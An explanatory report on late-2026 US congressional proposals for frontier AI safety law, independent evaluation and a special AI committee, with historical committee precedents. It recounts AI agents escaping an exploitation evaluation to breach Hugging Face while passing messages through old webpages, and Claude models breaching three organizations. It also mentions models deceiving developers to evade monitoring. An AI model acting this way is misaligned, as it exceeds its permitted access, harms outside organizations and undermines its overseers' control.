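# Proposals in the US Congress for an AI committee, catastrophic-risk law and independent evaluation of powerful AI systems

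## The proposals before Congress and what prompted them

No US federal law requires the companies that build the most powerful AI systems to test them for danger, or to tell anyone when one gets out of control. In the second half of 2026, members of both parties in Congress set out to change that. Some want a special committee on AI. Others have introduced or outlined bills against catastrophic AI risk, meaning the risk that a model contributes to mass casualties or very large damage. Many of those bills would have someone from outside the company check its work. None of the bills had become law by December 4, 2026. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026), published that day, reports that Congress had no clear consensus on which core ideas could make it into final legislation.

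For now, the rules on AI come from outside Congress. California, New York and Illinois have laws on frontier AI safety, according to Saxena (2026) in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. The White House has preferred voluntary commitments. In September, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed a non-binding accord with President Trump, with measures such as safety assessments by internal and external auditors. The executive branch has also intervened without a new statute, forcing Anthropic in June to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. That standoff ended when the administration lifted export controls on two of the models (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

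### Frontier models and three ways of checking them

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Examples in mid-2026 included OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Mythos 5. Capability is hard to define in a statute, so several bills instead measure the computation used in training. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sets the threshold at 10^26 operations, which are single arithmetic steps such as multiplications. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, which are further training that changes how a finished model behaves. The developer must also have trained the model on broad data and designed it for many kinds of task, so a system that only forecasts the weather would not qualify, however much computation it took.

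People in this debate often use "evaluation", "audit" and "verification" as if they meant the same thing. The bills attach different duties to them.

An evaluation is a test of what an AI model can do and how it behaves while doing it. Testers might, for example, put a model in a mock company network, tell it to break in, and watch how far it gets.

The FRONTIER Act would require large developers to hire a third party every year to audit whether they are following their published safety plans. For example, a plan might promise that only a few named employees can access a model's weights (the numbers produced by training, which a thief would need to copy the model). The auditor would read the access logs to check whether the company kept that promise. Neither the developer nor the auditor could hold a financial interest in the other.

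A developer can pass its audit by following a weak plan exactly. Verification under the FRONTIER Act is meant to catch weak plans. The government would license private bodies, called independent verification organizations (IVOs), to judge whether the plans and safeguards of the very largest developers reduce catastrophic risk to an acceptable level. For instance, an IVO might conclude that a developer's test of whether a model can help with biological weapons is so easy that it can't distinguish dangerous models from safe ones, even though the developer ran the test as promised.

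The safety plan, called a "frontier AI framework" in the bill and a safety framework in most other discussion, is a written account of how a developer assesses and limits catastrophic risk. Developers would have to report any "critical safety incident", which the bill defines to include theft of model weights and loss of control of a model. It can also include a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, if the deception materially raises catastrophic risk and did not occur in a test designed to provoke it.

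### From discussion draft to law

Members of Congress often start with a discussion draft, an unnumbered text they circulate for comment before introducing a bill. When a member introduces a bill, it gets a number (H.R. in the House, S. in the Senate) and goes to the committees with jurisdiction over its subject. A committee may hold a hearing and then a markup, where members amend the bill and vote on it. Most bills never get past committee. Those that do can go to the full chamber for a vote. The other chamber then has to pass the same text before the president can sign or veto it. Overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber.

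The FRONTIER Act shows how slow the early steps can be. It began as part of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a 269-page discussion draft that Rep. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Rep. Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released on June 4. The draft still had blanks for the committee's name and the bill's purpose. Saxena reports that the full bill would have gone to as many as eight House committees, so the two sponsors split it up. The House Science Committee approved its pieces in July, but none had reached the House floor by September 17. The safety provisions became the FRONTIER Act, which went mainly to the Energy and Commerce Committee. Obernolte, who called the process "frustratingly slow," was hoping for a hearing in November and a vote on a combined package in December.

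The 119th Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and every bill that has not become law by then lapses. Sponsors can reintroduce the same text in the new Congress under a new number, but the committee work starts over. Rep. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, wants his bill on shutting down AI systems passed in the few weeks that remain. Proposals that still lack a full text will in practice have to wait for the next Congress.

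### The Hugging Face breach and other incidents

Between July 11 and July 13, 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, which runs an open-source platform where AI developers share models and data. An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks on its own, using tools such as a web browser. OpenAI had been running an internal evaluation that "prompts models to pursue advanced exploitation" (quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill*, 2026), which means finding and using security holes. The agents took the exercise outside the test environment. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's proposed AI safety bill* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol and unreleased models broke out, and that agents left each other messages on defunct webpages and old wikis.

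METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, found that about 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents in the evaluation joined the attack (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*, 2026).

Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) says the company discovered on July 20 that its agents were likely responsible, and it told the public a day later. For roughly a week, OpenAI did not know what its models had done. Ten House members from both parties emphasized that delay in a September letter to the chamber's leaders, which FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails* describes. They argued that the country could not depend on "clearly risky testing protocols", or on companies choosing for themselves which incidents to make public. The public learned of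 OpenAI's role because OpenAI chose to report it, which supports making reporting compulsory. But the danger also arose during a safety test, so a law that requires more testing without rules on containment could lead to more such incidents.

On July 30 Anthropic said that Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model had breached three real organizations during misconfigured evaluations going back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). The House members' letter also cites an incident disclosed by Meta. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* adds two cases that surfaced later, a May incident involving RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages, and a June breach of an Australian government health portal. The harm so far is far below what the bills mean by catastrophe. Baker Botts'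 *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) finds no widespread deaths or damage above $1 billion in the laboratories' incident reports. Lawmakers who cite these incidents treat them as warnings of something worse.

The breach sped up the legislation, but most of the ideas came earlier. The Obernolte-Trahan draft was seven weeks old when the two sponsors introduced the FRONTIER Act on July 23, two days after OpenAI's disclosure. A Senate bill to require government testing was even older, dating from September 2025. Rep. Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican and co-sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, linked it to the breach in a statement released by Rep. Lori Trahan's office. She said that one of the country's most advanced systems had just broken out of its developer's testing environment, and that such an incident "shouldn't stay behind closed doors".

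### September's warnings and November's election

In the second week of September, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and wrote in a public thread that AI could "kill us all in a decade". On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for slower AI development. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of xAI agreed with him, and WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* describes such agreement as rare.

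Congress had already begun to react. Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat* lists what members did on Wednesday, September 9. Rep. Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, proposed a special session on AI. Rep. Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, called for a federal regulator like those for nuclear energy and airplanes. Sen. Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, told OpenAI that his subcommittee was investigating the breach, and Sen. Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, sent the company his own questions.

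Some people doubted the warnings. Sen. Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, and the White House adviser David Sacks shared posts asking whether Coxon had coordinated with nonprofits that donate to liberal causes. Coxon said leaving was his own decision. Taylor Budowich, who heads an advocacy group that supports Trump's AI agenda, dismissed the calls for regulation as "naked political activism". Trump wrote on September 14 that the idea of AI taking over and destroying the world was a "hoax". House Speaker Mike Johnson said Congress could not rush AI legislation. He then canceled the last day of votes that week, and the House recessed until after the midterms.

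The split is not strictly partisan. In the same week that Cruz questioned Coxon's motives, he called the technology "scary stuff" and backed work on a Senate bill against catastrophic risk.

The November 3 election changed who will decide on these proposals. Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House to the Republicans' 173, and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (Crowell & Moring, 2026) reports an exit poll in which 56 percent of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. That result cannot all be attributed to concern about frontier AI safety, because the question combined AI with data centers, and the ballot measures that voters passed that day targeted data centers, where the local worries were power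 bills and noise. A September AP-NORC poll is more relevant, finding that 64 percent of Americans thought AI was developing "too fast".

### The main proposals

The most detailed text is the House's FRONTIER Act. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records its referral to the Energy and Commerce Committee and, for the parts within its jurisdiction, the Science Committee. Trahan has been rewriting the bill since the election. Her main change concerns preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law. As introduced, the bill would stop states from adding new duties in several areas, but her revision would displace only weaker state laws. It would also expand incident reporting and add audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. Obernolte had not signed on by December 1, and Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that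 Trahan may go ahead without him.

On the day Trahan released her summary, three other House members published an outline of the SAFE AI Act. The bill would require safety frameworks and incident reporting, set civil penalties, and create a targeted emergency power to stop dangerous models, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026). The sponsors were still asking experts for comments on the bill's forthcoming text. Sen. Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, has also used the name SAFE AI Act for a separate proposal to have the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency, lead model testing.

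Senators Hawley and Blumenthal introduced S. 2938 (LegisLetter, *S. 2938*), the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Senate, 2025). It would set up a testing program in the Department of Energy. Developers above a computing threshold would have to submit their models before release (Biometric Update, *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*). They would also have to hand over code, training data and model weights on request (LegisTrack, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, 2025).

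In the other main Senate effort, Sen. Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, was working with Cruz and the Republican leader, John Thune, on a successor to a bill she and Thune introduced in 2023. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported on September 10 that the new bill might be introduced within a week. A day later, *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* (Rozen, 2026) described negotiators still debating whether to make companies responsible for safe design and what part federal courts should play. By September 15 the talks had reached a "duty of care", under which the commerce secretary could ask developers to prove they had taken reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). The bill had still not been filed the next day.

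The most restrictive proposal comes from Sen. Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, and Rep. Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat. It would permanently ban superintelligence, which their summary describes as AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance or has the means to dominate humans. It would also pause work on advanced AI until a federal agency is in place to review it. The maximum penalty would be 20 years in prison, according to Landes's *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*, which also gives the two bill numbers.

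Anthropic's draft, which has no sponsor in Congress, would bind the company itself. Anthropic took it to lawmakers privately. The draft would let the Commerce Department ask a federal judge to halt a model in narrow circumstances, and would bar every other agency from suspending one. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called it "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

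| Proposal | Lead sponsors | Date | Status on December 4, 2026 | Bill text public? | Purpose | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925 | Obernolte (R-CA), Trahan (D-MA) | Introduced July 23, 2026 | In House committees | Yes | Safety frameworks, audits, licensed private verifiers and federal emergency orders | LegiScan |
| Revision of the FRONTIER Act | Trahan | Summary released November 19, 2026 | Not introduced | No, section-by-section summary only | Same structure, but stricter state laws survive | Broadband Breakfast |
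| SAFE AI Act | Jacobs (D-CA), Maloy (R-UT), Beyer (D-VA) | Outline released November 19, 2026 | Not introduced | No, outline only | Federal minimum safety rules with outside checks | Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, S. 2938 | Hawley (R-MO), Blumenthal (D-CT) | Introduced September 29, 2025 | In Senate Commerce Committee | Yes | Compulsory testing by the Energy Department before release | LegisTrack |
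| Catastrophic-risk bill, no number | Klobuchar (D-MN), in talks with Cruz (R-TX) and Thune (R-SD) | Under negotiation September 2026 | Last reported, on September 16, as not introduced | No, as of September 16 | Developers' duty to prevent major harms, with government testing | WLRN |
| AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917 | Lieu (D-CA), Moran (R-TX) | Introduced July 23, 2026 | In House Homeland Security Committee | Yes | Developers keep the means to shut systems down, and Homeland Security can order it | Broadband Breakfast |
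| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, S. 5493 and H.R. 10538 | Sanders (I-VT), Casar (D-TX) | Announced September 3, introduced September 2026 | In committee in both chambers | Yes | Permanent ban on superintelligence and a pause on advanced AI | Landes |
| Anthropic's draft bill, no number | None in Congress | Reported October 16, 2026 | Private draft | No | Registered evaluators, and court-ordered halts at Commerce's request | Baker Botts |

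Several narrower bills deal with AI agents. The Stop Rogue AI Act, from Rep. Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Rep. Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, would have NIST write guidelines for organizations that use agents. A bill from Hawley and Sen. Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, would let victims of hacking by agents sue the operators and developers, and Trahan has a bill with the same aim.

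## A special committee on AI: proposals, powers and precedents

Neither chamber of Congress has a full committee devoted to AI. Bills on frontier models go to the committees on commerce, science, homeland security and other fields that AI affects, which is why the Obernolte-Trahan draft faced as many as eight House committees. Several members want a special committee to follow the whole subject. They have explained at length why Congress needs one but have said much less about its powers, especially whether it could send a bill to the floor.

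### The competing proposals

Obernolte, a Republican, backed the idea before Democrats took it up. In February 2025, he told Axios (2025) that he was pushing for an AI select committee in the House, meaning a committee that one chamber creates for a particular subject, often for a limited time. Other committees were already resisting because they feared losing jurisdiction, which he said he was "not trying" to take. House Republican leaders turned him down, arguing that existing committees could build on the work of an earlier AI task force, according to EuroZprávy.cz's *Žádná regulace AI nebude*, a Czech report that relays CNN's coverage.

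Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, asked the Senate leaders of both parties on September 9, 2026, to set up a bipartisan select committee on AI at the start of the next Congress. Senator Ben Ray Luján, a New Mexico Democrat, sent them a similar request on September 24. *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI* (Keith, 2026) reports that Luján wanted the panel to hold hearings, develop policy recommendations and coordinate AI work across the Senate. Luján left its membership and detailed jurisdiction open. Hindustan Times, citing people familiar with the talks, reported that House Democrats were meanwhile considering their own select committee if they won the midterms.

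After the election, the idea of a special committee became part of a leadership contest. Sen. Chris Van Hollen of Maryland was challenging Chuck Schumer of New York to lead the new Democratic majority, and Sen. John Hickenlooper of Colorado had endorsed neither man. On November 19, Hickenlooper (2026) wrote to both, asking for a "day-one plan for responsible regulation" that would include support for outside evaluation of AI models. He also suggested a Senate select committee with "the power and resources" to keep pace with the technology. He wrote that it could complement the existing committees while keeping a "constant spotlight" on AI, but he did not say how many members it would have or whether it could vote on bills. One of his arguments was that the committee would position Democrats as the party Americans trust on AI, which gives Republicans little reason to vote for it.

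Van Hollen answered on November 22 with a plan for a joint committee of House and Senate members. Giella (2026), in *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan in Chuck Schumer Senate Majority Leader*, reports that Van Hollen wanted it to develop bipartisan legislation and hear from a range of experts. But according to IBTimes UK's *AI Regulation Emerges as Key Issue in Chris Van Hollen's Bid* (2026), he said it would not take over the legislative work of existing committees. The two accounts are compatible because any member of Congress can introduce a bill, so the joint committee's members could draft one together. The standing committees, which are permanent and have fixed jurisdictions, could then amend the draft or ignore it.

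The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, also favors a committee drawn from both chambers, but for a more specific purpose. In *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance*, it considers the danger from automated AI research and development urgent enough to justify a committee. Van Hollen's committee would cover far more, since he argues that AI touches every standing committee in the Senate.

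| Proposal | Chamber | Membership | Remit | Could it send bills to the floor? | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luján's select committee | Senate | Bipartisan, no numbers given | Hearings, recommendations and coordination of AI work | Not requested; it would "complement, not displace" existing committees | Keith |
| Hickenlooper's select committee | Senate | Not specified | Helping the Senate keep pace with AI | Not specified | Hickenlooper |
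| Van Hollen's joint committee | Both | Bipartisan, no numbers given | Developing legislation and hearing experts | Apparently not; existing committees would keep their legislative work | IBTimes UK |
| House Democrats' select committee | House | Not announced | AI | Not announced | Hindustan Times |

### How Congress creates a committee and gives it powers

The House can create a select committee by simple resolution, which requires a majority of the members voting and no approval from the Senate or the president. A new majority can include the committee in the rules package that the House adopts when it first meets, and the speaker then appoints the members. House Democrats nominated Hakeem Jeffries of New York for speaker on November 18 by 251 votes to 11, according to KUNR's *Democrats formally nominate Hakeem Jeffries for speaker of the House* (2026). With at least 259 seats, his party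 could create an AI committee in January without Republican votes, provided enough of its own members supported it.

In the Senate, a resolution also passes by simple majority, but opponents can keep debating it, and ending the debate takes 60 votes. Democrats will have 56 seats. Even if all of them wanted a select committee, they would need four Republican votes to end the debate if opponents prolonged it.

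Both chambers must agree to create a joint committee. They can do so by statute, which President Trump could veto, or by concurrent resolution, which does not go to the president. Either measure would face the 60-vote hurdle in the Senate.

A committee's powers depend on the resolution or law that created it, and the word "select" in its name is a poor guide to them. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, created in 1976, receives bills, issues subpoenas and writes the annual intelligence authorization bill. The permanent Joint Economic Committee holds hearings and publishes studies but cannot send a bill to the floor of either chamber.

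The most important power for an AI committee would be jurisdiction over bills, which would let it "report" a bill, or send it to the full chamber with a recommendation. Without that power, the committee could publish model legislation, but the bill itself would go to a standing committee, whose chair might never schedule a vote. Van Hollen has also endorsed a change to Senate rules that would speed up floor action on certain bipartisan bills that committees have approved. An AI committee that could not approve bills could not help them qualify for this faster process.

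The founding resolution also needs to address subpoenas, which are legal orders to hand over documents or testify. Senate rules give subpoena power to standing committees, so a Senate select committee needs its own grant. Recent House select committees have differed in their subpoena power. The drafters also have to decide who can issue a subpoena. On some House committees, the chair can do so after only consulting the senior minority member, according to The Rio Times' *US Democrats’ Committee Chairs Take Shape* (2026). A committee with equal numbers from each party might require a majority vote, which would let either party block a subpoena.

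Subpoena power matters for frontier AI because the companies hold most of the evidence. After the Hugging Face breach, Congress depended on what OpenAI and the evaluators it let in chose to publish. An AI committee with subpoena power could demand the agents' logs and staff messages from the week before OpenAI worked out what had happened. If a company refused, the full chamber could hold it in contempt and refer the case to the Justice Department, which might decline to prosecute. An AI committee without subpoena power would be weaker than bodies already investigating, such as Hawley's subcommittee.

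The new committee would also need money and staff. Few congressional aides can judge whether a company's test for biological risk is sound, and those who can already have jobs with committees that will want to keep them. A select committee that expires after two years would have trouble hiring engineers away from AI companies, and it would lose them just as they had learned how Congress works. Luján seems to have had this in mind when he argued that caucuses and working groups can't replace an institution able to build expertise.

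### One forum or many

The first argument for a single forum is that many committees now share the subject. In the four months to July 2023, Congress held at least ten hearings on AI in eight committees or subcommittees, according to the Brennan Center's *Congress Is Woefully Unprepared to Regulate Tech* (2023), an essay calling for a committee on technology. The Senate Judiciary Committee questioned the head of OpenAI while the Armed Services Committee looked into AI and defense. Each committee sees the part of the problem that falls to the agencies it oversees. Luján made the same complaint three years later, writing that Congress was interested in AI but that the subject "does not fit neatly within a single policy lane".

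Frontier models make the difficulty worse because one model can raise concerns within several committees' jurisdictions. A system that can find unknown security holes is a matter for the homeland security and armed services committees. The same system may be capable enough in biology to interest the health committees, and the commerce and science committees oversee the Commerce Department office that tests it. If each committee writes its own section of a bill, a developer could face different definitions and reporting deadlines for a single model. In the present House, reconciling the sections has fallen to the sponsors and the party leadership.

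Expertise is a separate problem. Rep. Kat Cammack, a Florida Republican, has said that Congress lacks the will to act partly because many members don't understand the subject. Rep. Rich McCormick, a Georgia Republican, said that many of his colleagues couldn't turn on a mobile phone without help from their aides. EuroZprávy.cz also reports that Ted Lieu, the sponsor of the AI Kill Switch Act, replied that Congress regulates aviation and medicine without requiring members to hold a degree in either. Lieu is right that members can rely on experts, but then Congress needs experts of its own. Van Hollen wants to bring back the Office of Technology Assessment, a congressional agency that wrote technical studies until Congress stopped funding it in 1995. It could advise every committee without taking bills away from any chair.

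Chairs of existing committees have the most to lose from a new committee with real power. Sen. Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee until January, said that taking AI away from his committee and others "makes no sense", according to an AP report carried by WFTV. He did not reject legislation, though, and said in the same interview that he hoped the two parties would find common ground on catastrophic risk in the next Congress. His committee has the Hawley-Blumenthal testing bill, and he has been part of the talks on Klobuchar's bill.

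Two senior members of the incoming majority were noncommittal about the proposal. Ron Wyden of Oregon, who will chair the Finance Committee, told AP he would "want to see the specifics" and the list of topics. Bernie Sanders, who expects to chair the Health, Education, Labor and Pensions Committee, said AI had to be a priority "no matter what particular way we end up approaching it". Sanders was one of Van Hollen's few public backers in the leadership race, so loyalty to Schumer doesn't explain his reserve.

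Maria Cantwell of Washington, who is expected to succeed Cruz at Commerce, published a framework of six principles in October that includes safety standards and continuous testing. In the House, Zoe Lofgren of California, who is in line to lead the Science Committee, named AI as one of her three legislative priorities, along with quantum technology and fusion, in FedScoop's *House Democrats plot to make Trump’s science cuts ‘more difficult’*. These plans could hinder a special committee even if neither woman opposes it, because a chair who has spent months preparing a bill has little reason to hand it over.

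Some incoming House chairs are resisting a select committee on AI. Lau and colleagues cite a November report by Semafor that committee leaders were lobbying against one to protect their jurisdictions. Jeffries had declined to rule one out as recently as October. Alienating the chairs would be risky for him because they will have to deliver the rest of his program, but his majority is large enough that a few dissenters could not stop him.

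Schumer won the Senate leadership contest on December 1 with 38 of the 56 votes. Van Hollen, the committee's most prominent advocate, received 12, and six senators voted for someone else or not at all, according to Scripps News' *Senate Democrats stick with Schumer despite leadership challenge*. CBS News' *Schumer elected Senate majority leader, defeating progressive challenge from Van Hollen* traces the challenge mainly to progressive anger over Schumer's decision in 2025 to help Republicans avoid a government shutdown. It also credits Schumer's recruitment of candidates who won in November. The result is therefore poor evidence of how senators viewed the committee.

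As of December 1, Schumer had not said whether he supported a special committee. His spokeswoman said he had been working with the incoming committee heads to "develop an ambitious AI agenda", which suggests he plans to use the Senate's existing committees. Hickenlooper also has less leverage now that the contest is over, because he can no longer trade an endorsement for a commitment.

### What earlier AI efforts produced

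Schumer has tried a special process for AI before. In 2023, as majority leader, he convened nine "AI Insight Forums", where senators heard from technology executives, researchers and others behind closed doors. In May 2024 he and three colleagues, known as the AI Working Group, followed the forums with a roadmap, *Driving U.S. Innovation in Artificial Intelligence*, which recommended at least $32 billion a year in non-defense federal spending on AI. The group had no authority over any bill, so the roadmap left the legislation to existing committees, often using phrases such as "we hope committees will continue to seek outside input".

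Merve Hickok and Marc Rotenberg of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, a research and advocacy group, had asked Schumer in June 2023 to open the meetings to the public. In *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* (2026), they argue that his refusal helped to defeat the legislation. Executives got extraordinary access to senators while nobody outside the meetings could check their claims, and the Senate never published a full record. The public therefore had little idea what Congress was considering or why it needed to act. Bills on election deepfakes, high-risk AI systems and personal data all failed, despite support in both parties.

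Secrecy may have contributed, but it can't have been the only cause. Schumer blames Republicans for walking away from the negotiations, and standing committees hold public hearings on plenty of bills that never become law. Hickok and Rotenberg's criticism is stronger when it concerns who took part. The roadmap that came out of meetings with industry emphasized new funding and gave guardrails little attention. Hickok and Rotenberg now want the Senate to hold public hearings early in 2027, with workers, parents and independent scientists among the witnesses, and to set a timetable for legislation.

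The Center for American Progress' *Congress Must Go Beyond the AI Roadmap To Truly Protect Americans* was more favorable when the roadmap came out, welcoming it as evidence of agreement between the parties. Patrick Gaspard, then the center's president, said the most pressing next step was a federal privacy law, which Congress did not pass.

Speaker Mike Johnson announced a House task force in February 2024 to study how the country could stay competitive in AI while managing the risks, Fox News' *GOP Rep. Gimenez presses FBI chief on TikTok, artificial intelligence* reported. It had 12 members from each party, with Obernolte as chair and Lieu as co-chair. Its report, published that December, made 89 recommendations. The task force favored an incremental approach and a "sectoral regulatory structure", according to Steptoe's *Summary of the Bipartisan House Task Force Report on Artificial Intelligence*.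 Under that structure, a medical regulator would oversee medical AI and a financial regulator would oversee AI in banking.

That leaves a gap for general-purpose models, whose dangers aren't confined to one industry. The Center for AI Policy's *Hill Op-Ed* (2025) criticized the report for using the word "catastrophic" only once in 273 pages, in a footnote. A word count is a crude measure, and Obernolte later co-wrote the most detailed catastrophic-risk bill in the House. But the task force was not set up to produce such a bill and had no power to advance one. It ended with that Congress. The new House had not renewed it by mid-January 2025, according to Axios' *Key House tech panels take shape* (2025).

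In December 2025, Jeffries set up a Democrats-only Commission on AI and the Innovation Economy, led by Lieu, Josh Gottheimer of New Jersey and Valerie Foushee of North Carolina. *Leader Jeffries Announces New House Democratic Commission on AI* (Office of Rep. Zoe Lofgren, 2025) lists two further co-chairs, Lofgren and Frank Pallone of New Jersey, who serve because they are the senior Democrats on the Science Committee and the Energy and Commerce Committee, respectively. Including them avoids a dispute over jurisdiction, since the people who may soon control the House's main AI bills help run the commission.

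The commission has drawn a different criticism, over its members' campaign donations. Jeffries described it on television in September as the source of an "aggressive framework" for Congress. Truthout's *Democrats Backed by Industry Super PACs Are Writing the Party’s AI Plan* then reported a review of campaign records by The Lever, an investigative news outlet. The review found that AI investors, executives and political committees linked to the industry had given the commission's five members unusually large support. The donations show that the industry can direct its money at a small group once that group has charge of the subject, though they don't prove that the members would write a weak bill. The industry could do the same with a select committee.

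The newest body is the AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which House members launched in November. Its co-chairs are Democrats George Whitesides of California and Don Beyer of Virginia and Republican Nathaniel Moran of Texas, and more than two dozen members have joined. Beyer is a sponsor of the SAFE AI Act, and Moran is a sponsor of the AI Kill Switch Act. The caucus wants to help write and advance bills, and it plans to respond quickly when AI systems malfunction or are compromised. According to Lau and colleagues, members would use their contacts in companies and the intelligence community to find out what happened and advise Congress on a response.

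A caucus is a voluntary association of members and can work only through their contacts. It has no budget or staff, receives no bills and cannot issue subpoenas. If AI agents from another company broke out of a test next spring, the caucus could ask the company for an explanation, but the company could refuse. The caucus does have the advantage that it already exists. No committee chair fought its creation, because it takes nothing away from existing committees.

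### Committees that changed the law

Congress has previously put one joint committee in charge of overseeing a dangerous new technology. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 placed nuclear research and production under a civilian Atomic Energy Commission and created the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy to oversee it. The committee had nine senators and nine representatives, and no more than five from each chamber could belong to the same party. Both chambers had to send the committee every bill that dealt primarily with atomic energy, and it could report those bills back to both floors. The commission had to keep the committee "fully and currently informed", so members did not have to rely on newspapers or guess which documents to subpoena.

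They used these powers to write much of American nuclear law. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 allowed private companies to own reactors under federal license. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 limited those companies' liability for accidents. Because the same 18 people managed each bill in both chambers, the House and the Senate usually began with the same text and avoided much of the late bargaining that can kill a bill.

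The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which had long controlled nuclear legislation, promoted nuclear power as well as overseeing it. By the 1970s critics thought its members had grown too close to the industry and the Atomic Energy Commission, and no other committee had the information or authority to challenge them. In 1977 Congress took away the joint committee's power over bills, then abolished it and divided its work among several standing committees. Supporters of a powerful AI committee would need a way to prevent similar problems, such as an expiration date or a right for other committees to review its bills.

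The Joint Select Committee on Deficit Reduction had even stronger powers over the floor, but it failed to agree on a bill. Congress created it in August 2011, in the Budget Control Act, to find at least $1.5 trillion in savings over ten years. The four party leaders each appointed three members, including Van Hollen, who was then in the House. If a majority of the 12 agreed on a bill, both chambers had to vote on it by December 23 without amendments, and senators could not filibuster it. If the committee failed, automatic spending cuts would follow, which were meant to be so unpleasant that both sides would prefer a deal. The committee had six members from each party, so a deal required at least one member to side with the other party, and none did. The co-chairs announced the failure on November 21, and the cuts began in March 2013.

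That outcome is relevant to the proposals for a bipartisan AI committee, because giving the parties equal seats reassures the minority but also lets either party stop a bill. The parties disagreed far more deeply about taxes and spending in 2011 than they now do about whether a developer should report a loss of control. But they are divided over preemption, and an evenly split AI committee could deadlock on it.

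Congress has also used a select committee to assemble a single large bill. In June 2002, the House set up a nine-member Select Committee on Homeland Security to handle President George W. Bush's plan for a new department, which fell under many committees' jurisdiction. The standing committees reviewed their parts and sent in recommendations. The select committee, which consisted largely of party leaders, combined them and reported the bill. The House passed it in July, and Bush signed the final version in November. This arrangement would suit a package like the original Obernolte-Trahan draft, because the committee chairs would keep a role without each holding a veto. But conditions in 2002 were unusually favorable, because the September 11 attacks were less than a year old and the president himself had sent Congress the plan.

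The House Select Committee on the Climate Crisis had far less power. House Democrats created it in January 2019, when they last took the chamber from Republicans, after a dispute like the present one. Pallone, who was about to chair Energy and Commerce, argued that the existing committees could do the job. The House gave the new panel no authority to report bills or issue subpoenas. It held hearings and in June 2020 published a plan of more than 500 pages. Some of its recommendations became law in the infrastructure act of 2021 and the Inflation Reduction Act of 2022. Other committees wrote those laws, and it is hard to know how much the plan influenced them, because many of the ideas were already Democratic policy. House Republicans let the panel lapse when they took over in January 2023.

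That same month the House voted 365 to 65 to create a Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party. It can't report bills either, but it can issue subpoenas, and in 2025 it used them to demand information from three Chinese telecommunications companies. Its best-known legislative success is a bill to force TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or lose the American market. The committee's chairman and its senior Democrat introduced the bill in March 2024, and the Energy and Commerce Committee approved it 50 to 0 two days later. The House passed it within another week, and a revised version became law in April as part of a foreign aid package.

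The select committee's members had investigated the issue, drafted the bill and built support in both parties before it was introduced. They still needed Energy and Commerce to take it up, which was easier because the bill didn't transfer any of that committee's jurisdiction to others and because House leaders wanted it brought to the floor.

The China committee remains influential, but its existence has not ended the competition over who investigates its subject. It was one of two panels chosen to question Nvidia's chief executive in early December, according to IBTimes Australia's *House Intelligence Committee Is Dropped From Jensen Huang Hearing* (2026). Republicans had removed the House Intelligence Committee, whose senior Democrat, Jim Himes, warned that the decision "may delay getting to the truth" (Hendrix and Jackson, *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*,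 2026).

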